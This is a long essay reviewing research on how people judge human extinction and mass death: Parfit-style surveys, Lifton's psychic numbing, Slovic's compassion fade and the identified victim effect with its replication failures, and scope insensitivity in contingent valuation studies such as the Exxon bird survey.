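Schubert and colleagues explain the result in the plain version this way: people feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the middle outcome. If that is right, it is a problem for thesis 11, because people would be reacting to billions of deaths rather than going numb. But in these comparisons the researchers asked which difference was worse and inferred the feeling from the answers.

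The zebra result fits their explanation, since people probably care less about each dead zebra and have more attention left for the species. It also fits thesis 8. The world would continue after zebras went extinct, so people should find it easier to see the extinction as more than the loss of individual animals.

The sterility version is a better test because it removes the killing but keeps the end of humanity. If the missing frame were the only problem, the answers should have stayed the same. The share doubled among British participants, which supports the explanation based on victims. It rose by only ten points among Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than the British figures suggest.

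The effect of the reminder is harder for Anders to explain. A few sentences about the future roughly doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, in both countries. People who change their answers that easily were able to consider the loss of the future, but many of them just hadn't thought of it. Anders could object that participants can choose Parfit's answer without imagining anything, and that this is exactly what he meant by only knowing. The objection is sound, since nobody in these experiments had to picture the end of humanity. But it also means that people can reach Parfit's judgement without the imagination Anders demanded.

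### A separate way of thinking?

Before any such experiments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people switch to a different mode of thinking when they hear about extinction. He thought that death tolls far above the tens of millions killed in the worst catastrophes in written history, and especially the end of the species, seemed to enter a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. People who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They would be horrified at a plan to destroy Paris, yet they calmly discuss human extinction, which would include the destruction of Paris.

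Yudkowsky's explanation was that people evaluate descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "The end of the world" is a phrase from prophecy, novels and films, where it is a matter of taste whether the story ends happily. He thought people had plenty of material for imagining extinction, but that it was the wrong kind. This is nearly the opposite of Anders's thesis 8, that people have nothing to imagine extinction with.

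Yudkowsky called this only an anecdotal observation, and it is still not well tested. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from surveys in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent called it good. The last two groups could include the people Yudkowsky had in mind, but a survey would also have to ask them about the death of everyone in their own city to find out.

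The majority do not sound detached. Most American participants assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe with great suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. Progress and duty to descendants are close to what Anders meant by the frame, and people seem to think of them readily enough when given a list of reasons.

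Other people think about the end of the world in religious terms, but this does not always make them passive. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,409 US adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near rated global risks, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI, as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them, while those who thought a divine power would cause the end were less willing to support such measures.

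Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end more positively, as a step towards a better state. If the end is such a step, the frame survives and thesis 8 doesn't apply. The survey was correlational, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the responses. Asking about "the end of the world" is also different from asking about extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct within a hundred years, the median answer was 5 per cent.

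Yudkowsky also offered an explanation for inaction that doesn't require a failure of imagination. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room under a door. 75 per cent of people who were alone reported it, but only 10 per cent did when they were sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People look to others to find out whether there is an emergency, and they all see each other staying calm.

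### Failed imagination or a different ethical view

Most people do care about extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked how strongly they felt that humanity needed to prevent it, and the average answer was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when they asked other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

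People who disagree with Parfit about the lost future may simply hold a different ethical view. Parfit thought it matters greatly that happy people exist in the future. Others hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that never being born is bad for nobody. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Participants who said yes were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, commented that the experiments may only show that people's quick reactions differ from those of total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing.

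It also suggested that the utopia version may have led participants towards the desired answer. That is a reasonable worry, since the text dwells on the happiness of the survivors' descendants and gives no reason to think that unborn people might not count. But the version also described a very good future, whereas participants in the American survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was. A person who expects little from the future can value future people as much as Parfit did and still not think their absence a great loss.

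Schubert and colleagues point out that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit, so more careful thought might persuade others. But the test measures whether someone resists a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle, and it can't show that the intuitive answer about extinction is wrong. The existential-risk group's answers don't settle the matter either, since many of its members probably chose the cause because they already held Parfit's view. Among participants who read about the utopia, about a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. They had read about what extinction would take away, so it would be presumptuous to call them blind. Yudkowsky himself warned his readers against having too much fun "accusing others of biases" and advised them to look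 for factual errors first.

A different ethical view explains less well how likely people think extinction must be before it should be the top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked for this figure, the median was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, far above the 5 and 15 per cent that people in the same surveys gave as the actual chance. Yet a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even someone who cares only about people now alive would have a strong reason to act on it.

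Doubts about what governments could achieve might justify part of the difference. About two-thirds of one American sample leaned towards thinking that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but they may have thought the reduction would be small or very expensive. Even so, the figures seem to reflect difficulty with scale more than a moral theory. In an experiment with a thousand Americans, researchers asked half to set a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million before setting one for extinction. This reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent.

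It did not change how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying the chance of an event by its consequences did not change this either. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But the average answer on the same scale leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the experiment with the city and slightly against it in the one with the training, so something other than the training must have shifted it.

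## Psychic numbing: from Hiroshima survivors to experiments on giving

Lifton based his idea of psychic numbing on survivors of Hiroshima, whereas people who answer a survey about extinction are judging deaths that have not happened. Slovic later used the term for a response that he thinks almost everyone has to large numbers. Anders left open whether people cannot feel enough about mass death or are avoiding the feeling, and Lifton and Slovic give different answers.

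### Lifton's survivors

Lifton described his method in Partisan Review (1970). He spent six months in Hiroshima in 1962 and interviewed seventy-five survivors at length, mostly on tape. He picked about half of them at random from an official list, and the rest because they had worked for years on problems the bomb had left behind. The interviews led to his book *Death in Life*, which won a National Book Award in 1969, according to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*. He also compared these people with survivors of Nazi persecution, natural disasters and the medieval plagues. The comparisons are suggestive, but because of how he chose his sample, he could not say how common numbing was in any of these groups.

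Survivors told Lifton that they had very quickly ceased to feel. He called this "psychic closing-off" and thought it protected them. In a passage that Alvarez (1970) quotes, he explained that it works partly through denial, on the logic "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." It also spares the survivor a sense of complete helplessness, because by closing himself off he resists being changed by the force that has invaded his surroundings. Lifton thought the survivor temporarily gives up part of his sense of reality to avoid losing all of it permanently. As Lifton first described it, then, psychic numbing was a useful response to an extreme situation and was supposed to be temporary.

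People who reached Hiroshima after the bombing reacted in similar ways. Alexander Leighton, the psychiatrist who led an American survey team there in 1945, felt angry at first and then numb. He compared himself to someone in a dream trying to keep a nameless thing shut in a box. The dreamer puts the box inside another and ties each one down, but the thing keeps pushing against the last lid. The Japanese psychologist Kubo Yoshitoshi, whose mother, wife and eldest daughter had been in the city, recalled being too shocked by the destruction to shed a tear.

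Lifton noticed a change in himself too. His first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within days the same kinds of horror affected him less. He regarded this as closing-off. It may have been, but people also get used to what they hear every day. The death toll was the same in every interview, while the number of times he had heard about it grew.

Leighton's boxes fit the idea of a defence better, because the feeling was still there and took effort to hold down. Lifton, who sat on the committee that drafted the 1980 entry on post-traumatic stress disorder in American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, found the same thing in veterans of the Vietnam War. In The MIT Press Reader's *War Begets War*, he describes veterans whose numbing alternates with considerable anxiety. This suggests a way to tell numb people from those who are merely unmoved. If someone is holding a feeling down,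 it should break through from time to time.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Lifton's description of survivors made them out to be, put crudely, "a bunch of neurotics" and so discredited any insight they had gained and any action they might take because of it. That seems unfair to a study that examined the groups survivors founded and the writers and painters who tried to come to terms with the bomb. But the reviewer had a point about the vocabulary, because a psychiatrist who has a name for a psychological defence can easily mistake a considered attitude for a symptom.

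### People who only lived with the bomb

Lifton soon applied the idea to people who had never been near an atomic explosion. Lifton (1970) asked how prone the whole age had become to the survivor's guilt and numbing. A later article, *Beyond psychic numbing*, considered the psychological effects of stockpiling nuclear weapons, and found some hope in the public awareness then feeding the movement against them. He explained the step from survivors to everyone else most clearly in an interview, Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*. He said that the hydrogen bomb gave people the capacity to end the world, and that they took this in but suppressed it "with a considerable amount of psychic numbing".

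But numbing can only be a defence if there is a strong feeling to shut off. The survivors had seen corpses wherever they looked, whereas an American in 1955 had only read about the danger in a newspaper. Even Alvarez, who thought that Lifton had described something central to the twentieth century, wrote that the sense of disaster was "mercifully peripheral to the lives most of us lead". People for whom the danger is peripheral may never have felt strongly about it, so calling their calm "numbing" assumes an injury without showing that one occurred.

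Lifton's answer holds only if people did take in the threat. The outbreaks of fear in the 1960s give this some support, since a suppressed feeling might well break through in a crisis. However, people who had felt very little until a crisis frightened them would have behaved in the same way. The survivors could at least tell Lifton what they had seen before they became numb, whereas the general public usually has no such moment to describe.

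### Slovic's two curves

Lifton's definition of numbing covers both inability and reluctance to feel, but Slovic was mainly interested in inability. He credited Lifton with the phrase, which he took to describe how rescue workers in Hiroshima managed to function. He added that the numbing he studied was not beneficial, because it led to apathy. On his account, people can become numb without first being shocked, because feelings respond to numbers of lives much as eyes respond to light.

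In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough relative to what is already there. Slovic, in *Psychic Numbing*, illustrates this with candles, each of which stands for a life. The first one brightens a dark scene markedly, but going from thirty to thirty-one hardly seems to make a difference. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later showed that a power function describes many such sensations well. For lives, it can be written as

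v(n) = n^b

where n is the number of lives saved and v(n) is how valuable saving them feels, with the first life counting as 1. If b is 1, every life counts the same. If b is between 0 and 1, each further life adds less than the one before, and the smaller b is, the faster the curve flattens.

In Slovic's example, people will probably not feel much difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. If b is 0.5, the figure from some studies of brightness, felt value is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 87 people then has a value of about 9.33, and saving 88 about 9.38. The eighty-eighth life adds roughly 0.05, about a nineteenth of what the first life adds, though the eighty-eighth person has just as much to lose as the first.

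Slovic and three colleagues had tried to measure b for deaths in war, and Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, report the result as 0.32. They add that a war with nine times as many deaths therefore seemed about three times as great. This is a mistake, since nine to the power of 0.32 is about two, and three would require an exponent of 0.5. More importantly, the exponent rose to 0.99, which means almost no numbing, when participants saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. This is hard to explain if numbing comes from a fixed limit on feeling, unless people can feel the smaller daily figures but not the totals.

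Under the power curve, feeling grows slowly but never stops growing. Slovic also proposed a different response curve, on which it falls:

| Lives | Every life equal (b = 1) | Power curve, b = 0.5 | Power curve, b = 0.32 | Falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | highest point |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.25 | lower than for 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.95 | lower than for 2 |
| 88 | 88 | 9.38 | 4.19 | lower than for 8, or already collapsed |
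| 100 million | 100 million | 10,000 | 363 | collapsed |

The last row shows why Slovic wanted another curve. With b at 0.5, Szent-Györgyi would still have felt ten thousand times as much for a hundred million dead as for one suffering man, and he would hardly have talked about them impersonally. Slovic recognised that the power curve could not fully explain apathy towards genocide, because it implies a strong response to the first deaths that lasts as the toll rises. On the falling curve, feeling is greatest for a single person, starts to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number. Slovic gave no formula for this curve and did not say what that number would be.

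This decline is called compassion fade. It is a much stronger claim than the power curve, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. The power curve predicts that eight children in danger will move people more than one child does, while the falling curve predicts that they will move people less.

### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of lives seems to matter less when more people are in danger, an effect they named psychophysical numbing. They collected their first data in the summer of 1994, when more than a million Rwandans had fled to neighbouring Zaire. They asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country, choosing among aid programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other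 in a camp of 250,000.

The power curve predicts a clear preference for helping the small camp. If everyone in each camp were at risk and b were 0.5, the felt size of the tragedy would fall from 105 to 81 in the small camp, but only from 500 to 495.5 in the large one. Saving the same 4,500 people would therefore feel about five times as valuable in the small camp.

The students first compared each camp with a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large camp −0.20. The difference is small for such a long scale, but there should have been none if only the number of lives saved mattered. When asked directly at the end, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14 per cent preferred the larger one and 42 per cent had no preference.

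The researchers considered two good reasons why someone might prefer the small camp. Too little water in a huge camp could start a riot, and people saved by the water could easily catch the disease again. Only one student mentioned a riot, and of the seven who mentioned infection, several used it as an argument for the larger camp.

In a second experiment, 162 students at the University of Oregon judged whether to send a plane with a water purifier that could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. The researchers left out the 17 per cent who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The students also thought the plane slightly more beneficial where other aid already met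 much of the need. This fits the power curve, which gives the most value to the lives that bring a death toll close to zero.

A third group of 165 students played the chair of a charity with ten million dollars to give to a medical institution. They had to say how many lives a year a new treatment must save to deserve the money. About two-thirds set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. The median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues read this as numbing, but a careful chair might set a higher minimum without any numbing, because a treatment for a more common disease has more patients to reach and so could save more lives for the same money. When the students later saw the expected results of all three treatments side by side, only about 16 per cent ranked them by the proportion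 of patients saved.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments in Britain and the United States with 4,799 participants in all. The plane experiment replicated both times. The experiment with the 4,500 refugees gave the opposite of the original result in all three attempts, with participants preferring to save lives in the larger camp.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including the way participants compared the options. Another difference between the experiments that may matter is that the questionnaire about the plane told students what share of the need the plane would cover. In one pair of scenarios, it would raise the supply from 5 to 50 per cent of the need in the small camp and from 5 to 7 per cent in the large one. The robust finding may just be that large percentages impress people.

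Slovic describes an experiment on airport safety that supports the same conclusion. Students who were told that a measure would save 98 per cent of 150 lives at risk supported it more than students who were told that it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 per cent of the 150 got more support than saving 150 lives. Slovic's explanation is that 98 per cent is obviously close to the best possible result, whereas saving 150 lives is good in a vague way that people find hard to rate. This is convincing, but it means that the participants made the error because they had nothing to compare 150 with, not because the number overwhelmed them.

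### One child or several

The evidence for the falling curve comes mostly from appeals to help children. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The treatment cost the same for one child as for eight, 1.5 million Israeli shekels (about $300,000). In one experiment, according to Slovic, people gave far more to single children than to the eight together. In another, they reported more distress about one child than about the group.

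Kogut and Ritov then offered a choice between one of the children and the other seven, and 69 per cent chose the seven. The participants evidently cared about numbers once they could see both options. Their compassion for the group had seemed weak only when they had nothing to compare it with, as with the 150 airline passengers. People who hear about a genocide on the news usually have no comparison either, so the finding may still be relevant to them, but it does not look like a limit on how much they can value.

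In a version of the experiment where 120 participants imagined donating, giving names, ages and pictures increased donations mainly when there was a single child. This is a form of the identified victim effect, the greater willingness to help one named or pictured person than a statistical group. Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans recruited online, who imagined giving away at most five dollars. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details, alone or in combination, made a difference to what people would give or how distressed they felt. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as failed and records no others. The setting wasn't identical to the original, but the original researchers had presented the effect as a general fact about how people respond to individuals and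 groups, so it should also have appeared in a different country.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether compassion fades when the number of people in need rises from one to two. In an early version of the work they published in 2014, Swedish students could give money they had just earned to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her photograph. Another group read about Moussa, a boy of the same age, and a third read about both children. The students gave less to the pair than to either child alone. The size of the gift correlated fairly closely with the students' feelings when there was one child (r = 0.52), but much less when there were two (r = 0.19).

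These students rated how positive or negative they felt about donating, so their pleasure in giving may have faded rather than their pity for the children. A donor can picture one girl who will eat because of him, and may feel less satisfied when he has to divide a few coins between two children. That would be a reason to give less, but it is very different from indifference to mass death.

Rokia's story came from the most famous of these experiments, reported by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) in *Sympathy and callousness*. An experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone at a university in Pennsylvania and paid them five dollars each to fill in a questionnaire about technology. They then received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read that food shortages were affecting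 more than three million children in Malawi, along with similar facts about other countries, gave $1.17.

Half the participants in each group had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced gifts to Rokia to $1.36 and left gifts to the statistical victims practically unchanged at $1.26, so people became more consistent only by giving less to the girl. In a further experiment with 159 people, donations came to $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia and $1.14 when it contained only statistics. When the letter contained both, donations to Rokia came to $1.43, so the facts about millions of hungry people made participants less willing to help one of them.

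Small and colleagues attributed the difference to sympathy, which they thought a single girl arouses and statistics don't. Their measurements only partly support this. In the first experiment they asked participants how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so they don't show that statistics numbed the people who read them. Feelings predicted donations better in the group that had read about Rokia without the lesson, so people may have relied more on their sympathy when the appeal was about one girl.

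The letter about Rokia also included a promise that her life would "be changed for the better" by the reader's gift. The statistical letter had no such promise, and five dollars cannot do much for three million children. Participants could have felt sorry for all of them and still concluded that their money would make no difference. The researchers acknowledged this and tried to address it with another experiment, in which 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, while gifts to the statistical victims did not change. This is decent evidence that frame of mind affects giving, but the statistics may still have raised so little because people thought their gift would achieve little.

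All of this assumes that people respond differently to an identified victim than to statistics, which may not be true. Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this identified victim effect and did not find it. According to the figures in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, whether people read about an identified victim or statistics explained none of the variation in their responses, and the data were compatible with it explaining at most 0.3 per cent.

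A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had already found that the effect was weak. Across 41 effects from 22 experiments, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, which corresponds to a quarter of one per cent of the variation. The effect appeared mainly when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for the situation. The largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and corrected for those that failed to find an effect and went unpublished, the average fell to 0.002. A 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues did find compassion fade, with larger groups receiving less help on average, but unpublished failures may have inflated that average too.

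Famous cases outside the laboratory are not much better evidence. Slovic and his colleagues often mention Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The American public sent more than $700,000 for her. But many children in danger never become famous, and nobody counts what strangers send them. Large disasters can also raise large sums. Private donations after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 exceeded a billion dollars. Slovic credits the vivid coverage of individual victims, and he may be right. But if feeling collapsed as the number of victims grew, people who knew the death toll should have given less.

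So the falling curve has little reliable support at present, at least between one victim and eight. The experiments provide almost no evidence about what happens between eight and a hundred million. The power curve is better supported because it claims only that people respond too weakly to larger numbers, and economists have found much the same in surveys about birds and lakes.

### Do people suppress what they feel for groups?

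Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) proposed an explanation of compassion fade that is closer to Lifton's ideas than to Slovic's. They argued that groups in need can arouse strong emotions, but that people prevent those emotions because they expect them to be distressing and expensive. Somebody who feels sorry for eight children, for example, may end up paying to help them. Both the distress and the expense seem to grow with the number of victims, so people have more reason to feel nothing for a large group than for one child.

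Here numbing is again a defence, but against something much milder. Lifton's survivors closed themselves off from something that was already overwhelming them, while Cameron and Payne's donors anticipate a feeling and avoid it. The donors are more like the people in Anders's essay who called out "I know, I know!"

Cameron and Payne tested the idea by varying whether people expected to be asked for money. Their 120 participants read about either one child or eight children from Darfur. Half expected only to rate their emotions, while the other half also expected to say how much they would donate. Compassion was greater for one child than for eight among those who expected the donation request, but greater for the eight among the rest. If feelings were simply too limited for groups, the eight children should have received less compassion in both conditions, not only when participants expected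 to be asked for money.

That experiment had only about thirty people per condition. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) repeated it with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. It also pointed out a flaw in the design. One of the nine questions measuring compassion asked whether it would be appropriate to give money to the children, so even participants who were not supposed to think about donations had a reason to.

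In the larger experiment, participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. The interaction that Cameron and Payne had found did not appear. The researchers, some of whom worked at Slovic's institute, Decision Research, concluded that suppression was not the main explanation of compassion fade. But their result is just as hard to reconcile with the theory that feeling has a limit, because compassion did not fade.

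The donations were closer to the power curve. Participants imagined having $25 in their wallet, and 613 of the 1,177 were willing to give some of it away. Participants offered slightly more to the eight children than to the one, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people can feel more for a larger group and still offer it about the same amount.

Participants also rated their mood before and after they saw the photographs. Those who looked at eight children for a minute felt worse afterwards than those who looked at one, so if they were trying to protect themselves from the larger group, they did not succeed.

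## Scope insensitivity: when valuations do not follow quantities

In the larger Darfur experiment, compassion grew with the number of children, but the sums people offered hardly did. Scope insensitivity concerns the sums people offer, and it can occur without any loss of feeling, with lakes and birds as well as with people. Someone could be close to tears over dying birds and still name the same sum for two thousand as for two hundred thousand.

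### The bird study

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about eleven million gallons of oil. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for nonuse value, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* defines as the value people place on goods simply because the goods exist. Economists estimate it with surveys, a method they call contingent valuation. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether the method was accurate. One member, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that Exxon put no pressure on the team, although they knew their findings might be used in court.

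Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. The questionnaire was about ducks and geese that drown after landing on ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico. The government was considering a rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would pay each year to prevent the deaths. One group read that about 2,000 birds died annually, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

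The researchers left out 350 answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to paying at all. The remaining respondents said they would pay $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The median was $25 in every group. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test".

Scope elasticity expresses such a result as one number:

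elasticity = ln(payment for more ÷ payment for less) ÷ ln(larger quantity ÷ smaller quantity)

For the smallest and largest numbers of birds, this gives

ln(88 ÷ 80) ÷ ln(200,000 ÷ 2,000) = 0.095 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.02

An elasticity of 0 means that the payment does not change with the quantity, and an elasticity of 1 means that it rises in proportion, so people who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would pay $8,000 for 200,000. If payments follow Slovic's power curve, the elasticity equals his exponent b. The payment in Atlanta rose by $8, whereas it would have risen to $800 with b at 0.5, and to about $350 even with the 0.32 from the study of war deaths.

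The answers within each group varied so widely that the true difference could have been as large as about $37. Even that would mean an elasticity of only 0.08, so chance does not explain why the payments were so far from proportional.

The questionnaire may partly explain why valuations did not follow the number of birds. All three versions proposed putting nets over the same 250,000-plus ponds, so respondents who tried to work out their household's share of the cost had good reason to give the same figure whatever the number of birds. The versions also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. Respondents who went by these percentages may have thought all three losses were small.

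The bird study is also an extreme case. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, collected other results from which elasticities follow:

| What people valued | Quantity multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected in four western US states | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
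| Reduction in deaths from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented in Britain | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |

The two highest figures are for dangers to people, but they are still far below 1. An elasticity also depends on what the researcher counts. In another wilderness survey, by the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues, people said they would pay about $29 to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57. The elasticity by number of areas is 0.25. But the single area was one of the largest, with about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity by acreage is 0.44.

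### Why the payments barely rise

Kahneman and his co-authors argue that people value a large set by picturing a typical member of it. The story about the ponds probably brings to mind one exhausted bird covered in oil, and people express in dollars how strongly they feel about that bird. On this account, the picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the feeling does not fade as the number grows, and the dollar amount stays the same.

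The same thing seems to happen with pain. People looking back on an unpleasant experience, such as holding a hand in cold water, tend to judge it by a typical moment and neglect how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole episode seem less bad, although it then contains more pain. The explanation is more credible because it applies beyond surveys about wildlife, but no one in the bird study was asked what they had pictured.

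Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier proposed that people in these surveys are paying for moral satisfaction, the pleasant sense of having contributed to a good cause. A small good deed may provide nearly as much of it as a large one. In their 1992 telephone survey, one group said it would pay an average of $136 for better environmental services, a category meant to include disaster preparedness. A second group said it would pay $152 for disaster preparedness alone, and a third said $123 for just rescue equipment and personnel. Yet when the first group divided up its $136, it gave only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel.

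Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness. He also thinks the motive is irrelevant, because someone who would really pay $80 for a good conscience would still pay $80. That is a fair reply if the question is whether people would pay, but it is less satisfactory if a court wants to know what 2,000 dead birds are worth, because the $80 would measure what a good conscience is worth to people.

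A study at a San Francisco science museum is relevant to both explanations. Visitors evaluated 37 public problems, most of them environmental. Some said how much they would pay towards a solution, while others rated the problem's importance or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The ranking by payment resembled the ranking by importance (a correlation of 0.76), even though rating a problem's importance does not give people the satisfaction of having contributed. This suggests that the sums largely express an attitude to the problem, as Kahneman and his co-authors hold. But the payments matched the ratings of expected satisfaction slightly better (0.84), so the study does not rule out moral satisfaction as an explanation.

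Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuation by feeling from valuation by calculation. People who go by feeling respond to whether there is anything to save, but hardly to how much there is. The value they assign therefore jumps between zero and some small quantity and stays nearly level after that. People who calculate respond more evenly to each increase. In one experiment, people considered donating to save either one panda or four. They offered considerably more for four than for one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either number when they saw pictures.

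Hsee and Rottenstreich also ask how long people would work for $60 if they were willing to work three hours for $30. Someone who calculates at a constant rate would say six hours, but someone who goes by how attractive the money feels might say only a little more than three, because $60 does not feel twice as good as $30. If Hsee and Rottenstreich are right, a vivid picture can make people less sensitive to numbers by encouraging them to go by feeling. This is almost the opposite of numbing, in which people respond too weakly because they feel too little.

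Economists have explanations that do not involve error. One is that most households could not afford $8,000 a year for birds, but this does not explain why they would spend $80 on the first 2,000. A household that can spare $88 and cares about every bird equally could offer 88 cents for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

Another explanation is that each additional bird may matter less once people have saved some. This is reasonable up to a point, particularly for someone who cares about the survival of the species and knows that millions of birds will remain. However, in an early survey, Toronto residents valued cleaning up every polluted lake in Ontario only slightly more than cleaning up the lakes of a single region. Kahneman and colleagues point out that if people's desire for clean lakes really were satisfied so quickly, polluters could leave most of the province's lakes dirty at almost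 no loss to the public.

### Do well-designed surveys show sensitivity?

Carson, who had worked on the opposite side from Desvousges in damage cases, thought insensitivity was mostly a sign of a bad survey. He listed more than thirty studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and the group with more to gain would pay significantly more. Nineteen concerned goods with substantial nonuse value. He attributed the exceptions to small samples, vague descriptions and hurried settings such as shopping malls. He also calculated from Kahneman's graph that the Toronto residents would have paid about 50 per cent more for all of Ontario's lakes, a larger difference than "only slightly" more suggests.

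Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, had already argued that flaws in a survey can make respondents look insensitive to scope when they are not. One such flaw is describing a plan that respondents doubt will work. In a Kentucky survey, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving three-quarters of them, probably because saving every farm sounded impossible. In a second Exxon experiment, respondents would pay no more to reduce the harm from all oil spills than from small ones alone, but according to Carson, they had read that the plan was less likely to work for large spills.

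One of the two studies that Carson considered strongest has a different weakness. In it, people would pay more to help four species recover from chemical pollution off Los Angeles than to help two. The smaller programme covered two fish species, the white croaker and the kelp bass, and the larger one added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. As Kahneman and his co-authors noted, the result may just show that Americans care more about eagles than about white croakers.

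Counting successful tests has a more general problem. The usual test checks only whether people would pay significantly more for the larger amount, and Carson acknowledges that it does not specify how much more they should pay. Any difference above zero becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough. With a larger sample, even the study by Desvousges and colleagues, the most famous example of scope insensitivity, would have counted as evidence of sensitivity. They calculated that the differences they found between the largest number of birds and the other two would have been significant, under their main statistical model, with about a thousand people per version.

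The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average answers, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. Carson showed that a few very large answers had distorted these averages. Without the two largest, the averages rose from $54 to $62 to $88, which supports his claim that people noticed the number of birds. But the increase was still only about 1.6-fold for a hundred times as many birds, an elasticity of 0.11.

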